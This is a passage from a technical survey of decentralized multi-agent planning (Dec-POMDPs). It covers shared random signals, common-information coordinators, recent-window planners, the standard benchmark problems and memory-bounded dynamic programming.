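NP is provably smaller than NEXP, so fixing the size of deterministic controllers makes planning easier in the worst case. By contrast, Bernstein and colleagues expect exact planning over a finite horizon to take doubly exponential time. But the best three-node controllers may be far worse than the best plan, and these proofs don't limit how much worse. Planning with fixed-size controllers is also still NP-complete and can take a great deal of computation, so practical algorithms usually find only a local optimum, a joint policy that no single agent can improve alone.

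### Shared random signals

A finite-horizon team with full memory never needs to randomize. An agent with few memory states sometimes does, because random choices can get it out of a low-reward loop that it doesn't remember being in. But teammates that randomize separately will often choose actions that don't fit together.

A correlation device solves this with a random signal that all agents see. The device is a small machine with its own nodes and a random rule for moving between them. Each agent can use the device's current node when it picks an action and its next memory state. The device runs independently of the world and of the agents, so it gives them no information about what anyone has observed. The agents could replace it with a list of random numbers given to all of them before the start.

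*Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the benefit of a shared coin with a problem that has two states and two agents, who can't tell the states apart. In state 1, the team receives a reward of R if both agents choose A, and the world moves to state 2. In state 2, it receives R if both choose B, and the world moves back to state 1. Every other joint action gives −R and leaves the state unchanged. If the agents have no memory and each flips its own coin, they choose the right pair a quarter of the time and average −R/2 per step. If they share one coin, they choose it half the time and average 0. Over an infinite horizon with discount factor γ = 0.9, the expected total reward is −5R with separate coins and 0 with a shared coin.

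A single bit of memory helps much more here. If each agent has two nodes and alternates between A and B, the team makes at most one mistake and then earns R at every step, for a total of at least 8R. This fits the general rule that larger controllers can match whatever a correlation device achieves. For any fixed list of random numbers, the agents follow an ordinary joint policy, and the device's value is the average over all lists. At least one list must do as well as the average, so the agents could follow that list without the device, using extra memory to keep their place in it.

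In Dec-Tiger, two agents who open doors at random lose an average of 57.5 points per step if they flip separate coins and 15 if they share one. The shared coin prevents most of the loss, but the agents still don't know where the tiger is, and they would lose only 2 points by listening. Amato and colleagues nevertheless found that adding a correlation device improves fixed-size controllers with a limited increase in space and time.

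### Planning from what everyone knows

A message, unlike a random signal, gives the agents common information about the world, things that every agent knows and knows the others know. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, showed how a planner can use common information to turn a team problem into a problem for one decision-maker. In their model, each agent has a private memory and access to a shared one, and a fixed protocol determines what each agent copies from its private memory to the shared one at each step. No agent forgets anything in the shared memory.

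1. Split what each agent knows into common information and private information.
2. Imagine a coordinator who sees only the common information. At each step, it gives every agent a rule, called a prescription, that assigns an action to each possible content of that agent's private information.
3. Each agent looks up its private information in its rule and acts.
4. The agents share whatever the protocol requires, and the coordinator updates its belief about the state of the world and everyone's private information.

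The agents can do without an actual coordinator. Its choices depend only on information that all the agents share, so each agent can compute the same rules itself. Since the coordinator is a single decision-maker facing a hidden state, its problem is an ordinary POMDP whose actions are sets of rules. Nayyar and colleagues proved that the best plan for this POMDP is also the best plan for the team.

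The smallest example has one step and two agents. Both agents see a shared bit, each also sees a private bit, and each chooses between two actions. An agent can face four situations, so it has 16 strategies, which makes 256 pairs of strategies. The coordinator handles the two values of the shared bit separately and compares 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of rules for each, so it needs 32 evaluations.

The saving is much larger in Dec-Tiger. Suppose the agents share their actions and sounds without penalty, but one step late. At the third step, both know what both heard after the first listen, and each also knows its own second sound. Each agent can therefore be in eight situations, which gives it 3^8 = 6,561 strategies for that step and gives the pair about 43 million joint strategies. For each of the four combinations of first sounds, the coordinator chooses only what each agent does if its second sound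 is "left" and if it is "right". That gives 9 rules per agent and 81 pairs, so the coordinator needs 4 × 81 = 324 evaluations.

If the first sounds agree, then under the best rules both agents open the door opposite that sound, whatever they heard second. An agent whose second sound contradicts the first still does better to open the door with its partner (9.5 points) than to listen while the partner opens it alone (−7.5). If the first sounds differ, both listen. The three-step plan is worth 8.8, compared with 5.2 for a team that cannot communicate and 13.0 for a team that shares every sound immediately. A free message that arrives one step late therefore provides a little under half of the gain from an immediate one.

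The longer the delay, the more an agent knows that its partner doesn't, and the more rules the coordinator must compare.

| Delay in steps | Possible private sounds | Rules per agent | Pairs of rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 81 |
| 2 | 4 | 81 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 8 | 6,561 | 43,046,721 |
| 4 | 16 | 43,046,721 | about 2 × 10^15 |

If the agents share everything immediately, no private information remains, the rules become plain joint actions, and the problem is an MPOMDP. If they never share anything, each rule must cover an agent's entire history, and the coordinator faces the original difficulty in a different form. The tutorial *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) lists several arrangements between these extremes, including periodic sharing, to which researchers had already applied variants of the approach.

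Messages thus limit how much private memory a plan has to handle, but the common information still grows at every step. If agents share joint actions and sounds throughout Dec-Tiger, there are up to 36^19 possible common records after 19 steps, or about 4 × 10^29. To bound the planning time, a planner must shorten this record too.

### When a recent window is enough

Liu, You and Zhang (2026) proved in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* that a planner can do this while also deciding what the agents should tell each other. In their model, each time step has a communication phase and an action phase. The agents share some information at no cost under a fixed protocol, called baseline sharing. They can then share more of their private information at a communication cost, and everything they share goes to the whole team.

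The result depends on the information structure, the pattern of who knows what and when. The structure is quasi-classical if, whenever one agent's action influences what another agent later knows, the second agent also knows everything the first one knew when it acted. Silent Dec-Tiger is not quasi-classical because agent 1 can make agent 2's next sound uninformative by opening a door, and agent 2 never learns what agent 1 had heard. With baseline sharing one step late, the structure is quasi-classical, because agent 2 has agent 1's earlier sounds by the time the action affects what agent 2 hears. In a quasi-classical team, an agent has no reason to signal through its actions, since the others already know what it would signal.

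Liu and colleagues need several assumptions, and they show for each of those in the table that planning can remain hard without it.

| Assumption | Difficulty when it alone fails |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline sharing makes the information structure quasi-classical | PSPACE-hard |
| Agents decide what to share using common information only | NP-hard |
| Agents never share or use a past action that had no effect on the state | NP-hard |
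| If any one agent's observations are left out, the others' still tell different beliefs about the state apart | PSPACE-hard |

The proof for the top row embeds an arbitrary single-agent POMDP in a three-agent team. Agent 1 makes the important decisions using the POMDP's poor sensor, while agents 2 and 3 see the state much better. The team is well informed, but if the penalty for communicating is too high, agent 1 must solve the hard POMDP alone.

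Requiring agents to decide what to share using only common information rules out a useful plan in Dec-Tiger. In the two-step problem, having agent 2 speak only after hearing "left" beats complete silence for any message cost below 23. The rule forbids this plan because agent 2's decision to speak depends on its private sound. Under the rule, agent 2 must either always send the sound or never send it, and sending is worthwhile only for message costs below 11.5. The theorem therefore guarantees a near-optimal plan only among those that obey the rule, and a plan that uses silence to convey information may do better.

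Observations must also reveal enough about the state, a condition called observability. If two people hold different beliefs about the state, their predictions of the next joint observation must differ by at least a fixed fraction g of the difference between their beliefs. (The papers write γ for this fraction, but it is not the discount factor.) Both differences are measured as sums of absolute differences in probability. In Dec-Tiger, while both agents listen, certainty that the tiger is on the left and certainty that it is on the right differ by 2. The corresponding predictions for one agent's sound, 85–15 and 15–85, differ by 1.4, so g is 0.7. If the sounds were pure noise, g would be 0. Dec-Tiger does not fit the condition exactly, because a sound that follows an opened door is noise.

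Observability makes old information lose its influence. Suppose one listener starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left and another with 0.9. After three sounds from the left, their beliefs are 0.995 and 0.999. The information behind their initial disagreement now matters little, so a planner can drop it. For single agents, Golowich and colleagues proved in 2022 that a window of recent actions and observations is enough. In their bound, the window's length grows logarithmically with the number of states, the horizon and the required precision, and in proportion to 1/g⁴, so halving g makes the window sixteen times as long.

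The planner of Liu and colleagues uses these pieces in turn, first splitting each step into a communication step and an action step, which doubles the horizon. It then plans as if the agents also shared certain past actions, so that the coordinator's belief depends only on the common information and not on the agents' earlier rules. Otherwise, it would have to consider every possible set of earlier rules. Next, it cuts the common information down to a recent window and works backwards from the last step, choosing the best prescriptions for each possible content of the window. For a three-step window in Dec-Tiger, that is at most 36³ = 46,656 cases per step, however long the horizon. Finally, it converts the plan into one that doesn't need the extra sharing, without losing value.

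Limiting memory to a window introduces two errors, one in predicting rewards (at most ε_r) and one in predicting what the agents will share next (at most ε_z). The plan's expected total reward is within 2H̄ε_r + H̄²ε_z of the best possible, where H̄ is twice the number of steps. For a ten-step problem, the bound is 40ε_r + 400ε_z, so it is tight only if the planner predicts the shared information very accurately.

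Liu and colleagues also need to assume that the planner can find the best combination of prescriptions for each possible content of the window in polynomial time. This one-step problem is NP-hard in general, but they list cases where the assumption holds, for example when a single agent controls the state and the reward is a sum of separate parts for each agent. Dec-Tiger meets none of their conditions for one-step delays, but it has only 81 pairs of rules, few enough to check them all.

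For eight kinds of baseline sharing, most of them with extra conditions of this sort, the planning time is quasi-polynomial. It grows roughly like K^(log K) for a problem of size K, which is between polynomial and exponential. With K = 1,000, that is about 10^30 operations, compared with 10^301 for 2^K. The algorithm therefore avoids exponential growth but is still too slow for problems of that size. A learning version, which starts without knowing the model, has quasi-polynomial bounds on both its running time and the amount of experience it needs.

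Liu and colleagues also ran the learning algorithm on two small benchmarks, with baseline sharing delayed by one step and 20 random seeds. In Dec-Tiger with ten steps and rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the team scored 3.31 without extra messages, 3.69 with a penalty of 0.01 per shared item, and 3.87 with full sharing and no penalty. On a 3 × 3 grid, the scores in the same order were 0.73, 1.03 and 0.15. Extra information without a penalty can't make an optimal team worse, so the learning procedure must have failed in the last case. The experiments show that the algorithm runs on small problems, but they don't test how tight the theoretical guarantee is.

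### A weaker condition for a single agent

Dobson and colleagues relaxed the observability condition for ordinary, single-agent POMDPs. Their result applies to a team only if all agents share all their observations immediately and without a communication penalty, because the team then plans as one agent.

Their condition is that the POMDP is ρ-decodable, meaning that someone who sees only the latest observation can correctly guess the state with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. In the tiger problem, one sound allows a correct guess 85% of the time, so ρ is 0.85 while the agent listens.

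Decodability covers cases that observability excludes. For example, a robot in a building with 100 rooms and 50 wall colours, each colour in exactly two rooms, can guess its room correctly half the time, so ρ is 0.5. But believing it is in one red room leads to the same predicted observation as believing it is in the other, so g is 0. In the other direction, Dobson and colleagues proved that observability with constant g implies decodability with ρ of at least g²/9. Decodability is also easier to check, because a linear program computes the best ρ in polynomial time, while computing the best g is NP-hard.

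The planner guesses the state after every observation. Over a long enough stretch of L steps, at least one guess is almost certainly right. If the agent could identify that guess, it could discard everything before it. Because it can't, it keeps the last L actions, observations and guesses, along with a rounded probability for each possible time of the latest correct guess. These probabilities can depend on the entire past, so the method can work even when old information keeps its influence, provided that information can be summarized compactly.

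With rewards between 0 and 1, horizon H and permitted error ε, L is about (2/ρ) · ln(4H²/ε). For a problem with the same three actions, two sounds and two states as the tiger problem, but with sounds that are always 85% accurate, L is 25 for 100 steps and a total error of 1. The recent actions, observations and guesses alone then have up to 12^25 possible combinations, or about 10^27. The planning time is again quasi-polynomial. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the hardness of logical puzzles, is true, no algorithm can do substantially better across all such problems.

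Dobson and colleagues leave open how many bits of memory the agent needs while it acts. Let K be an upper bound on the horizon and on the numbers of states, actions and observations. For a fixed error and a fixed ρ or g, both their method and that of Golowich and colleagues need on the order of (log K)² bits. With K = 1,000, that is about 100 bits, up to a constant factor, while storing the full history could take 20,000. Nobody has proved that this many bits are necessary. The lower bound on planning time doesn't prove it, because a much smaller controller might exist and still take that long to find.

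## The benchmark problems

Worst-case proofs are a poor guide to how a planner will perform on a particular problem, so researchers also test planners on a shared set of small problems. Dec-Tiger is the best known. Most of the others come from robotics and networking, and nearly all have two agents. A score on one of these problems is hard to interpret without knowing how a very simple plan would score on it and whether memory or messages could help at all.

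### The standard problems

In the broadcast channel, two network nodes share a line that can carry one message at a time. Ooi and Wornell studied the problem in 1996, and Hansen and colleagues turned it into a Dec-POMDP in 2004. Each node has a buffer that holds one message and decides at every step whether to send. The team earns 1 for each message that gets through. If both nodes send at once, the messages collide and the team earns nothing. When a node's buffer is empty, a new message arrives with probability 0.9 per step at node 1 and 0.1 at node 2. At the start, only node 1 has a message.

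If node 1 always sends and node 2 never does, the team earns 1 at the first step and 0.9 on average at each later step. No plan can earn more than 1 per step, so this plan, which uses no memory, messages or observations, already gets more than 90% of the highest conceivable reward. Node 2's messages are never sent, but the reward doesn't depend on that. A weak planner can still score far below this plan, but planners that at least match it can differ only slightly in score, even if one is much better than another.

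The broadcast channel problem has two versions. *Execution-Time Communication Decisions for Coordination of Multi-Agent Teams* (Roth, 2007) describes the one in which a node observes only whether there was a collision. Bernstein, Hansen and Zilberstein changed this in 2005 so that each node also sees its own buffer, which gives five possible observations instead of two.

Amato and colleagues adapted the recycling robots problem from a one-robot example in Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook. The state consists of the two robots' battery levels, each high or low. At every step, each robot looks for a small can, tries for a large can, or recharges. The reward is 2 for each small can and 5 for a large can, which the robots can collect only if both try for it together. Trying for a large can drains the battery faster than looking for a small one. If a robot's battery runs out, someone carries it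 to the charger, and it starts the next step with a high battery.

Two robots that both collect small cans earn 4 points between them, so cooperating adds 1 point and a failed attempt to cooperate loses 2. Messages about battery levels could help them decide whether to try. Memory matters less, because each robot sees its own battery exactly and can't affect its partner's. The problem therefore meets Goldman and Zilberstein's independence conditions, and a robot needs only its latest observation and the time. In the infinite-horizon version, extra memory states are useful mainly for keeping time. Oliehoek and Amato use the same name for a larger problem that doesn't meet these conditions, because it includes the robots' positions and the contents of the cans.

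Bernstein, Hansen and Zilberstein also introduced the meeting-on-a-grid problem in 2005. Two robots move around a 2 × 2 grid and receive a reward of 1 for every step they spend on the same square. A robot senses only whether there is a wall to its left or right. Every square has a wall on exactly one of these sides, so the robot knows its column but not its row. Remembering its moves can help it work out the row. Neither robot senses the other, so a message could also help.

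Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis introduced FireFighting in 2008. Two agents face a row of houses, usually three, and at every step each agent picks one house where it will fight fire.

- Two agents at the same house put its fire out completely. A lone agent lowers the fire by one level, with certainty if the neighbouring houses aren't burning and with probability 0.6 if one is.
- An unattended fire grows by one level with probability 0.8 if a neighbouring house is burning and 0.4 if not. Fire also spreads to unattended houses next door.
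- The team loses one point per step for every level of fire that remains.
- An agent sees flames with probability 0.2 at a house with no fire, 0.5 at level 1 and 0.8 at higher levels.

In the firefighting problem, each observation concerns a single house and changes the odds of a serious fire versus no fire by at most a factor of four. An agent therefore has little to remember or report, and the problem mainly tests whether a planner can handle 432 states.

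Cooperative box pushing is based on a robotics task that Kube and Zhang described in 1997. Seuken and Zilberstein (2012) formulated it as a Dec-POMDP in *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs*. Two robots on a small grid can turn left, turn right, move forward or stay, and each action fails 10% of the time. One robot can push a small box, but the large box moves only if both push at the same moment. The robots earn 10 for pushing a small box into the goal area and 100 for the large box. Each robot loses 0.1 per step, and 5 whenever it runs into a wall or a box it can't move. Once a box reaches the goal, the robots and boxes return to their starting positions. Each robot observes only whether the square directly in front of it is empty or contains a wall, the other robot, a small box or the large box.

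The starting position is fixed, so the robots can agree beforehand who goes where. A robot facing the large box is uncertain only about whether its partner is also in place. A message would remove this uncertainty but adds little, because pushing too early loses 5 points in a task worth 100. Seuken and Zilberstein chose the problem for its five observations, which make dynamic programming require much more computation. If the planner keeps three plans per agent, each round produces 4 × 3⁵ = 972 candidates per agent, compared with 27 in Dec-Tiger.

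Amato and Zilberstein added the Mars rovers problem in 2009. Two rovers visit four sites on a 2 × 2 grid. Two of the sites need both rovers to drill at the same time, and a single rover can sample each of the other two. Drilling at a drilling site earns a large reward, and sampling at any site earns a small one. Drilling at a sampling site brings a large penalty, and repeating an experiment brings a small one. The problem resets when all four sites are done.

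Each rover sees which site it is at and whether anyone has already worked there, so it doesn't need to remember either fact. Sinha and colleagues print one plan for the rovers as a table with a row for each step and a column for each of the eight observations. For ten steps, such a table has 80 entries per rover, while a rover's policy tree has 153 million nodes. Reactive policies do well on both Mars rovers and box pushing, so neither problem is a strong test of memory, despite its size.

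The sensor network problem, which Nair and colleagues modelled in 2005, has many agents, unlike the other problems. Each sensor scans in one direction or switches off to save power, and learns only whether it detected an intruder. The team gets a larger reward if several sensors scan the intruder's position together. The problem has no standard size. If each sensor can scan in four directions or switch off, ten sensors have about 9.8 million joint actions and 1,024 joint observations. A planner can handle this only by exploiting the fact that each sensor shares rewards with its neighbours alone, so good results here are weak evidence about teams in which every agent affects every other.

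The table gives the size of each problem and the number of deterministic joint policies for a horizon of 4, from the counting formula given earlier. The years are those of first publication. (Three of the papers went online only later, so they also appear with the dates 2011 and 2012.)

| Problem | States | Actions per agent | Observations per agent | Introduced by | Joint policies, horizon 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
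| Dec-Tiger | 2 | 3 | 2 | Nair and colleagues, 2003 | 2 × 10^14 |
| Broadcast channel | 4 | 2 | 2 | Hansen and colleagues, 2004 | 10^9 |
| Broadcast channel, buffers visible | 4 | 2 | 5 | Bernstein, Hansen and Zilberstein, 2005 | 10^94 |
| Meeting on a grid (2 × 2) | 16 | 5 | 2 | Bernstein, Hansen and Zilberstein, 2005 | 10^21 |
| Recycling robots | 4 | 3 | 2 | Amato and colleagues, 2007 | 2 × 10^14 |
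| Box pushing | 100 | 4 | 5 | Seuken and Zilberstein, 2007 | 10^188 |
| FireFighting (3 houses) | 432 | 3 | 2 | Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2008 | 2 × 10^14 |
| Mars rovers | 256 | 6 | 8 | Amato and Zilberstein, 2009 | 10^910 |
| Sensor network, 2 sensors with 4 directions | varies | 5 | 2 | Nair and colleagues, 2005 | 10^21 |

### What the size of a problem predicts

The number of joint policies doesn't depend on the number of states. FireFighting has 108 times as many states as recycling robots and the same number of joint policies, although each of its policies takes longer to evaluate. The two versions of the broadcast channel have the same four states, but their policy counts differ by a factor of about 10^85.

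The counts also overstate how much a good planner has to search. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) describes a planner that discards impossible histories and merges two histories of an agent if they give it the same probabilities for the state and for the other agents' histories. After ten rounds of listening in Dec-Tiger, an agent has 1,024 possible histories, but only the number of "left" sounds matters, so 11 groups are enough. In the two-observation broadcast channel, if node 1 always sends and node 2 never does, there are no collisions and each node has a single possible history. When no histories can be merged, comparing them only adds to the planning time.

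Karabulut and Braun examined how the size of a model relates to its worst-case policy space when many agents are interchangeable. If eight of twelve identical agents choose action a and four choose b, all 495 ways to assign those actions have the same effect, so the model can store one entry for the counts. The model then grows polynomially with the number of agents instead of exponentially.

Braun and colleagues (2022) had also used such counts for the policies, which made the policy space extremely large. In a group of twelve Dec-Tiger agents, anywhere from 0 to 12 may hear "left", so the group's plan needs 13 branches after each step instead of 2, and each node has 91 possible combinations of actions. Karabulut and Braun instead keep an ordinary policy tree for each agent and count how many agents follow each tree. Their formulas give these numbers for Dec-Tiger with a horizon of 2.

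| | 2 agents | 12 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transition table, ordinary model | 36 entries | 2,125,764 entries |
| Transition table with counts | 24 entries | 364 entries |
| Joint policies, ordinary model | 729 | 1.5 × 10^17 |
| Joint policies if actions and observations are counts | 1,296 | 3 × 10^27 |
| Joint policies if the planner counts policy trees | 378 | 2.7 × 10^9 |

A smaller model can therefore have a far larger policy space. Counting policy trees avoids this problem but does little to limit growth with the horizon. With twelve agents and one more step, the last entry rises from 2.7 × 10^9 to about 10^31. For two agents, the method only halves the number of joint policies, and Karabulut and Braun note that the extra bookkeeping is worthwhile only in large teams, so the method offers little for the standard benchmarks.

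### Problems built to test communication

The simplest communication test is Dec-Tiger with a penalty for each message. Papers differ in how accurately the agents hear, which changes the value of a message. Roth lowered the accuracy from 85% to 70% (65% for three agents). At 70%, two matching sounds are enough for a fully informed team to open a door, but one sound isn't enough to make an agent send a message. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) uses 75%. The table is based on the earlier two-step plan with one exchange of sounds. Without messages, the best two-step plan is worth −4 in every version.

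| Accuracy | Belief after two matching sounds | Value with a free exchange | Highest worthwhile cost of the exchange |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% (standard) | 0.97 | 10.8 | 14.8 |
| 75% (Al-Husseini and colleagues) | 0.90 | 5.4 | 9.4 |
| 70% (Roth) | 0.84 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

Dec-Tiger is a poor test of choosing what to communicate, because both sounds are equally strong evidence. Roth and colleagues therefore built the Colorado/Wyoming problem in 2006. Two agents on a 5 × 5 grid don't know whether they are in Colorado or Wyoming. They must meet in Denver if they are in Colorado, or in Cheyenne if they are in Wyoming, and then both signal. The team earns 20 for a joint signal at the right place and loses 50 for one at the wrong place. It loses 100 if only one agent signals or if they signal from different squares, and it loses 1 for each move. Both agents always know both positions, so the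 only hidden fact is whether they are in Colorado or Wyoming. With 25 squares per agent, the problem has 2 × 25 × 25 = 1,250 world states.

| Observation | Probability in Colorado | Probability in Wyoming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Plain | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Sign for Pikes Peak | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Sign for Old Faithful | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Observing one mountain raises the belief in Colorado from 0.5 to 0.63, and observing one Pikes Peak sign raises it to 0.75, slightly more than two mountains do. An agent that can send only one observation should send the sign. Whether this choice matters depends on how communication is charged or limited. Roth distinguishes a fixed cost per message, a fixed cost per observation, and a bandwidth limit of k observations every n steps. With a fixed cost per message, an agent may as well send everything and only has to decide when. The other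 two schemes also test its choice of which observations to send.

Roth's meeting-under-uncertainty problem tests timing in a different way. Two robots on a 3 × 3 grid each know their own square but not their partner's. They must signal together from one particular corner, with the same rewards of 20, −50 and −100 as in Colorado/Wyoming, and the run ends after any signal. Moves fail 10% of the time. A robot needs its partner's position only when it is about to signal, so a planner that makes the robots exchange positions at every step wastes most of its messages. In the similarly named meeting-on-a-grid problem, the robots collect a reward for every step they share a square and don't signal.

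In the 2026 benchmarks by Al-Husseini and colleagues, agents automatically share their full histories whenever the state of the world or their own actions allow it, so a plan has to bring them into a position where they can share. The agents don't decide whether to send a message, and there is no penalty for sharing.

| Problem | The agents share their histories when |
| --- | --- |
| Dec-Tiger | both listen (sharing then succeeds 75% of the time) |
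| FireFighting | both fight the same house |
| Box pushing | both are on marked communication squares |
| Mars rovers, survey-site beacons | both are at or next to the same sampling site, before anyone samples it |
| Mars rovers, drill-site beacons | both are at or next to the same drilling site, before anyone drills it |
| Mars rovers, right band | both are on the right side of the grid, with at least one site unfinished |
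| Maritime evacuation | one vehicle has arrived and the other is one square away |

The maritime evacuation is a new problem with 512 states, three actions and two observations. An aircraft and a ship on a 4 × 4 grid must pick up a patient together and deliver the patient to a hospital together. Each can wait, advance towards the current target or attempt the exchange, and each observes only whether it has reached the target. The aircraft advances with probability 0.95 and the ship with 0.85, so the ship tends to fall behind. The reward is 5 for a joint pickup and 12 for a joint delivery, and each succeeds 95% of the time. The penalty is 0.3 for each step, 1 for an attempt in the wrong place and 6 for an attempt without the partner, which equals the penalty for 20 steps of waiting. The two share histories at the patient's location only if the aircraft has arrived first, but at the hospital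 they can share them whichever arrives first.

These variants show how much a team gains from opportunities to communicate, which depends on the problem. In FireFighting, even unlimited sharing adds almost nothing. Because the rules fix when agents communicate and what they share, the variants can't show whether an agent would choose good moments to speak or good content.

### Comparing scores and finding the problem files

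A score is an expected total reward, so two scores are comparable only if the horizon, discount factor and starting state match. In the most common run in Roth's six-step Dec-Tiger experiments, the agents listened twice, opened the correct door, then repeated this sequence. The total reward for this run is 21.4 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 32 without discounting.

Equal scores can also be misleading. In the broadcast channel, the plan in which only node 1 sends earns 9.1 both over ten undiscounted steps and over an infinite horizon with a discount factor of 0.9. The match is a coincidence, and the same plan would earn 90.1 over a hundred undiscounted steps. Scores also depend on the starting state. If node 1 started with an empty buffer, the infinite-horizon score would drop to 8.1. The starting state matters even more in box pushing, where a random start would prevent the robots from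 agreeing on their routes beforehand.

Dividing scores by the number of steps doesn't make them comparable across horizons. In box pushing, the team earns nothing until a box reaches the goal, so a horizon one step too short can lose the whole 100 points. Scores with communication also depend on whether the penalty applies to each message or each exchange, and on whether it is subtracted from the reported score.

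Shared files remove some of these differences. The MADP toolbox, a software package for multiagent planning, includes many of the benchmarks in a plain-text format, and the MASPlan website also collects problem files. The toolbox's Dec-Tiger file lists the agents, states, actions and observations, a uniform starting distribution, a discount factor of 1, and the probabilities and rewards. It doesn't set the horizon, and papers on infinite-horizon problems replace the discount factor, usually with 0.9.

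Karabulut and Braun's appendix reprints the Dec-Tiger file with the same hearing probabilities for both positions of the tiger, evidently a misprint. With those numbers, the sounds would give no information about the tiger's position, and the best plan would be to listen forever.

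## Experiments with planners that keep only a few plans per agent

Most published scores on the benchmark problems come from planners that discard nearly all possible plans as they run. The early ones modified an exact method, dynamic programming over policy trees, which Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein published in 2004.

### Exact dynamic programming and its storage problem

Exact dynamic programming builds policy trees from the last step backwards. Each round after the first performs an exhaustive backup, which makes every tree that starts with some action and continues, after each observation, with a tree from the previous round. For each pair of trees p and q and each state s, the planner stores the expected reward from that point to the end:

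V(p, q, s) = R(s, a, b) + Σ Pr(s′, o₁, o₂ | s, a, b) · V(p after o₁, q after o₂, s′)

Here a and b are the first actions of p and q, and the sum is over next states and observations. The values on the right come from the previous round, so the planner never has to re-evaluate a whole tree.

After each backup, the planner prunes each agent's trees. For each tree, it solves a linear program to check whether the tree beats all the alternatives under some probability distribution over the states and the other agent's trees. If no such distribution exists, the planner deletes the tree. Deleting one agent's trees can make some of the other agent's trees useless, so the planner alternates between the agents until nothing changes. Pruning never lowers the value of the best joint policy.

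In Dec-Tiger, pruning mostly removes trees that start by opening a door. The sound after a door opens is noise, so a tree that reacts to it is worth exactly the average of two trees that ignore it, and one of those two is at least as good. This leaves at most 15 of the 27 two-step trees. The next backup makes up to 3 × 15² = 675 trees per agent, of which at most 255 survive, and the backup after that makes up to 195,075. A value table for that many four-step trees per agent needs about 76 billion numbers, or some 600 gigabytes.

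The planner keeps so many trees because it can't yet determine which situations will arise. It keeps a tree that opens the tiger's door if that tree is the best response to a partner who opens the same door, even though no sensible partner would do that. The planner can determine which trees were worth keeping only when it reaches the first step.

### Keeping the best few trees

Memory-bounded dynamic programming (MBDP), described in Seuken and Zilberstein's *Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for DEC-POMDPs* (2007), builds plans backward and uses simulations that run forward from the known starting point to estimate which situations matter. Each round has four steps.

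1. Back up all the kept trees, which gives each agent |A| · MaxTrees^|Ω| candidates, where |A| is the number of actions and |Ω| the number of observations.
2. Choose a simple policy, run it from the start to the step that the new trees will cover, and take a likely joint belief at that point.
3. Evaluate every pair of candidates at that belief, keep the best pair and remove its trees from the candidates.
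4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each agent has MaxTrees trees, and delete the rest.

After the last backup, the planner picks the best pair of plans for the actual starting distribution. The beliefs it plans for come from simple policies, including one that acts at random and one that would be best if the agents could see the state after every step. The planner can also run the whole procedure again, using the plan it has just found as the source of beliefs.

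Time and memory grow only linearly with the horizon because every round does the same amount of work. In Dec-Tiger with MaxTrees at 3, each agent has 27 candidates per round, which form 729 pairs. Each pair is evaluated in two states, so a round computes 1,458 values. The next round uses just the 18 values for the kept pairs. The finished plan also grows linearly because trees share their branches.

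Earlier planners could not get beyond about 10 steps on the benchmarks. Seuken and Zilberstein reported results for 100,000 steps of the broadcast channel, computed within 24 hours. Over 100 steps of the same problem, MBDP scored 90.29, only 0.19 more than the plan in which node 1 always sends and node 2 never does, so the result is much stronger evidence of speed than of the quality of the plans.

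MBDP's weakness is that it picks trees for a joint belief, which no agent has while it acts. Suppose the planner is choosing two-step trees for three-step Dec-Tiger. If both agents have listened once, the joint belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.97, 0.5 or 0.03. At 0.97, the best pair of trees opens the right-hand door whatever the agents hear next, for an expected value of 15.9. The optimal plan needs a tree that listens again and opens the right-hand door only after a second sound from the left. A pair of such trees is worth 13.3 at 0.97, so the planner discards it. With the trees it keeps for these three beliefs, its best plan is to listen three times, which is worth −6, compared with the optimal 5.19.

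At a belief of 0.85, the order is reversed, with the cautious tree worth 7.9 and opening the door regardless worth 7.5. An agent holds this belief when it has heard one sound and does not know what its partner heard. With beliefs of 0.85, 0.5 and 0.15, the planner finds the optimal plan. MBDP scored 5.19 for three steps, so its simple policies must have supplied suitable beliefs, but the method does not guarantee that they will.

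### Making each backup cheaper

MBDP's work per round still grows exponentially with the number of observations. In box pushing, keeping three trees gives each robot 972 candidates, which make 944,784 pairs. The planner needs a value for each pair in each of the 100 states, or about 94 million values per round.

Improved MBDP, also from 2007, backs up only the most likely observations. For example, a robot that has just turned away from a door is unlikely to see that door next, so the planner can ignore that branch during the backup. The planner ranks observations by their probability at the chosen belief and builds trees that branch only on the top maxObs of them. It then fills in each missing branch by trying the kept trees one after another.

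| Observations backed up | Trees per agent | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all 5 | 972 | 944,784 |
| 3 | 108 | 11,664 |
| 2 | 36 | 1,296 |

With maxObs at 3, improved MBDP scored 2,112 over 100 steps of box pushing, where random actions score −121. Planning took about 500 seconds per step of the horizon, or roughly 14 hours in total, compared with 30 seconds per step with maxObs at 2. Seuken and Zilberstein called these results preliminary.

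They also proved that neglecting observations reduces a plan's value by at most T² · (1 − c) · (Rmax − Rmin), where T is the horizon and c is the smallest probability, at any step, that the selected observations cover what the agents see. The reward range in box pushing is 110, so over 100 steps any two plans differ by at most 11,000. The bound is below 11,000 only if c exceeds 0.99. It also does not include the loss from keeping only three trees.

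Carlin and Zilberstein's observation compression (MBDP-OC, 2008) merges observations according to how much value the merger loses, because an unlikely observation can be the one that matters most. Two frequent observations can share a branch if the same next policy tree is best after both, while a rare observation keeps its own branch if a different tree is best.

Other successors avoid generating all the candidates. Amato, Dibangoye and Zilberstein, in *Incremental Policy Generation for Finite-Horizon DEC-POMDPs* (2009), work out which states are still possible after an action and an observation, and attach only trees that could be useful in those states. For example, a robot that sees a wall in front of it can rule out most of the grid. The technique helps little in Dec-Tiger, because either sound can occur with the tiger on either side. It loses no value and works with any planner that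 uses backups, including exact dynamic programming.

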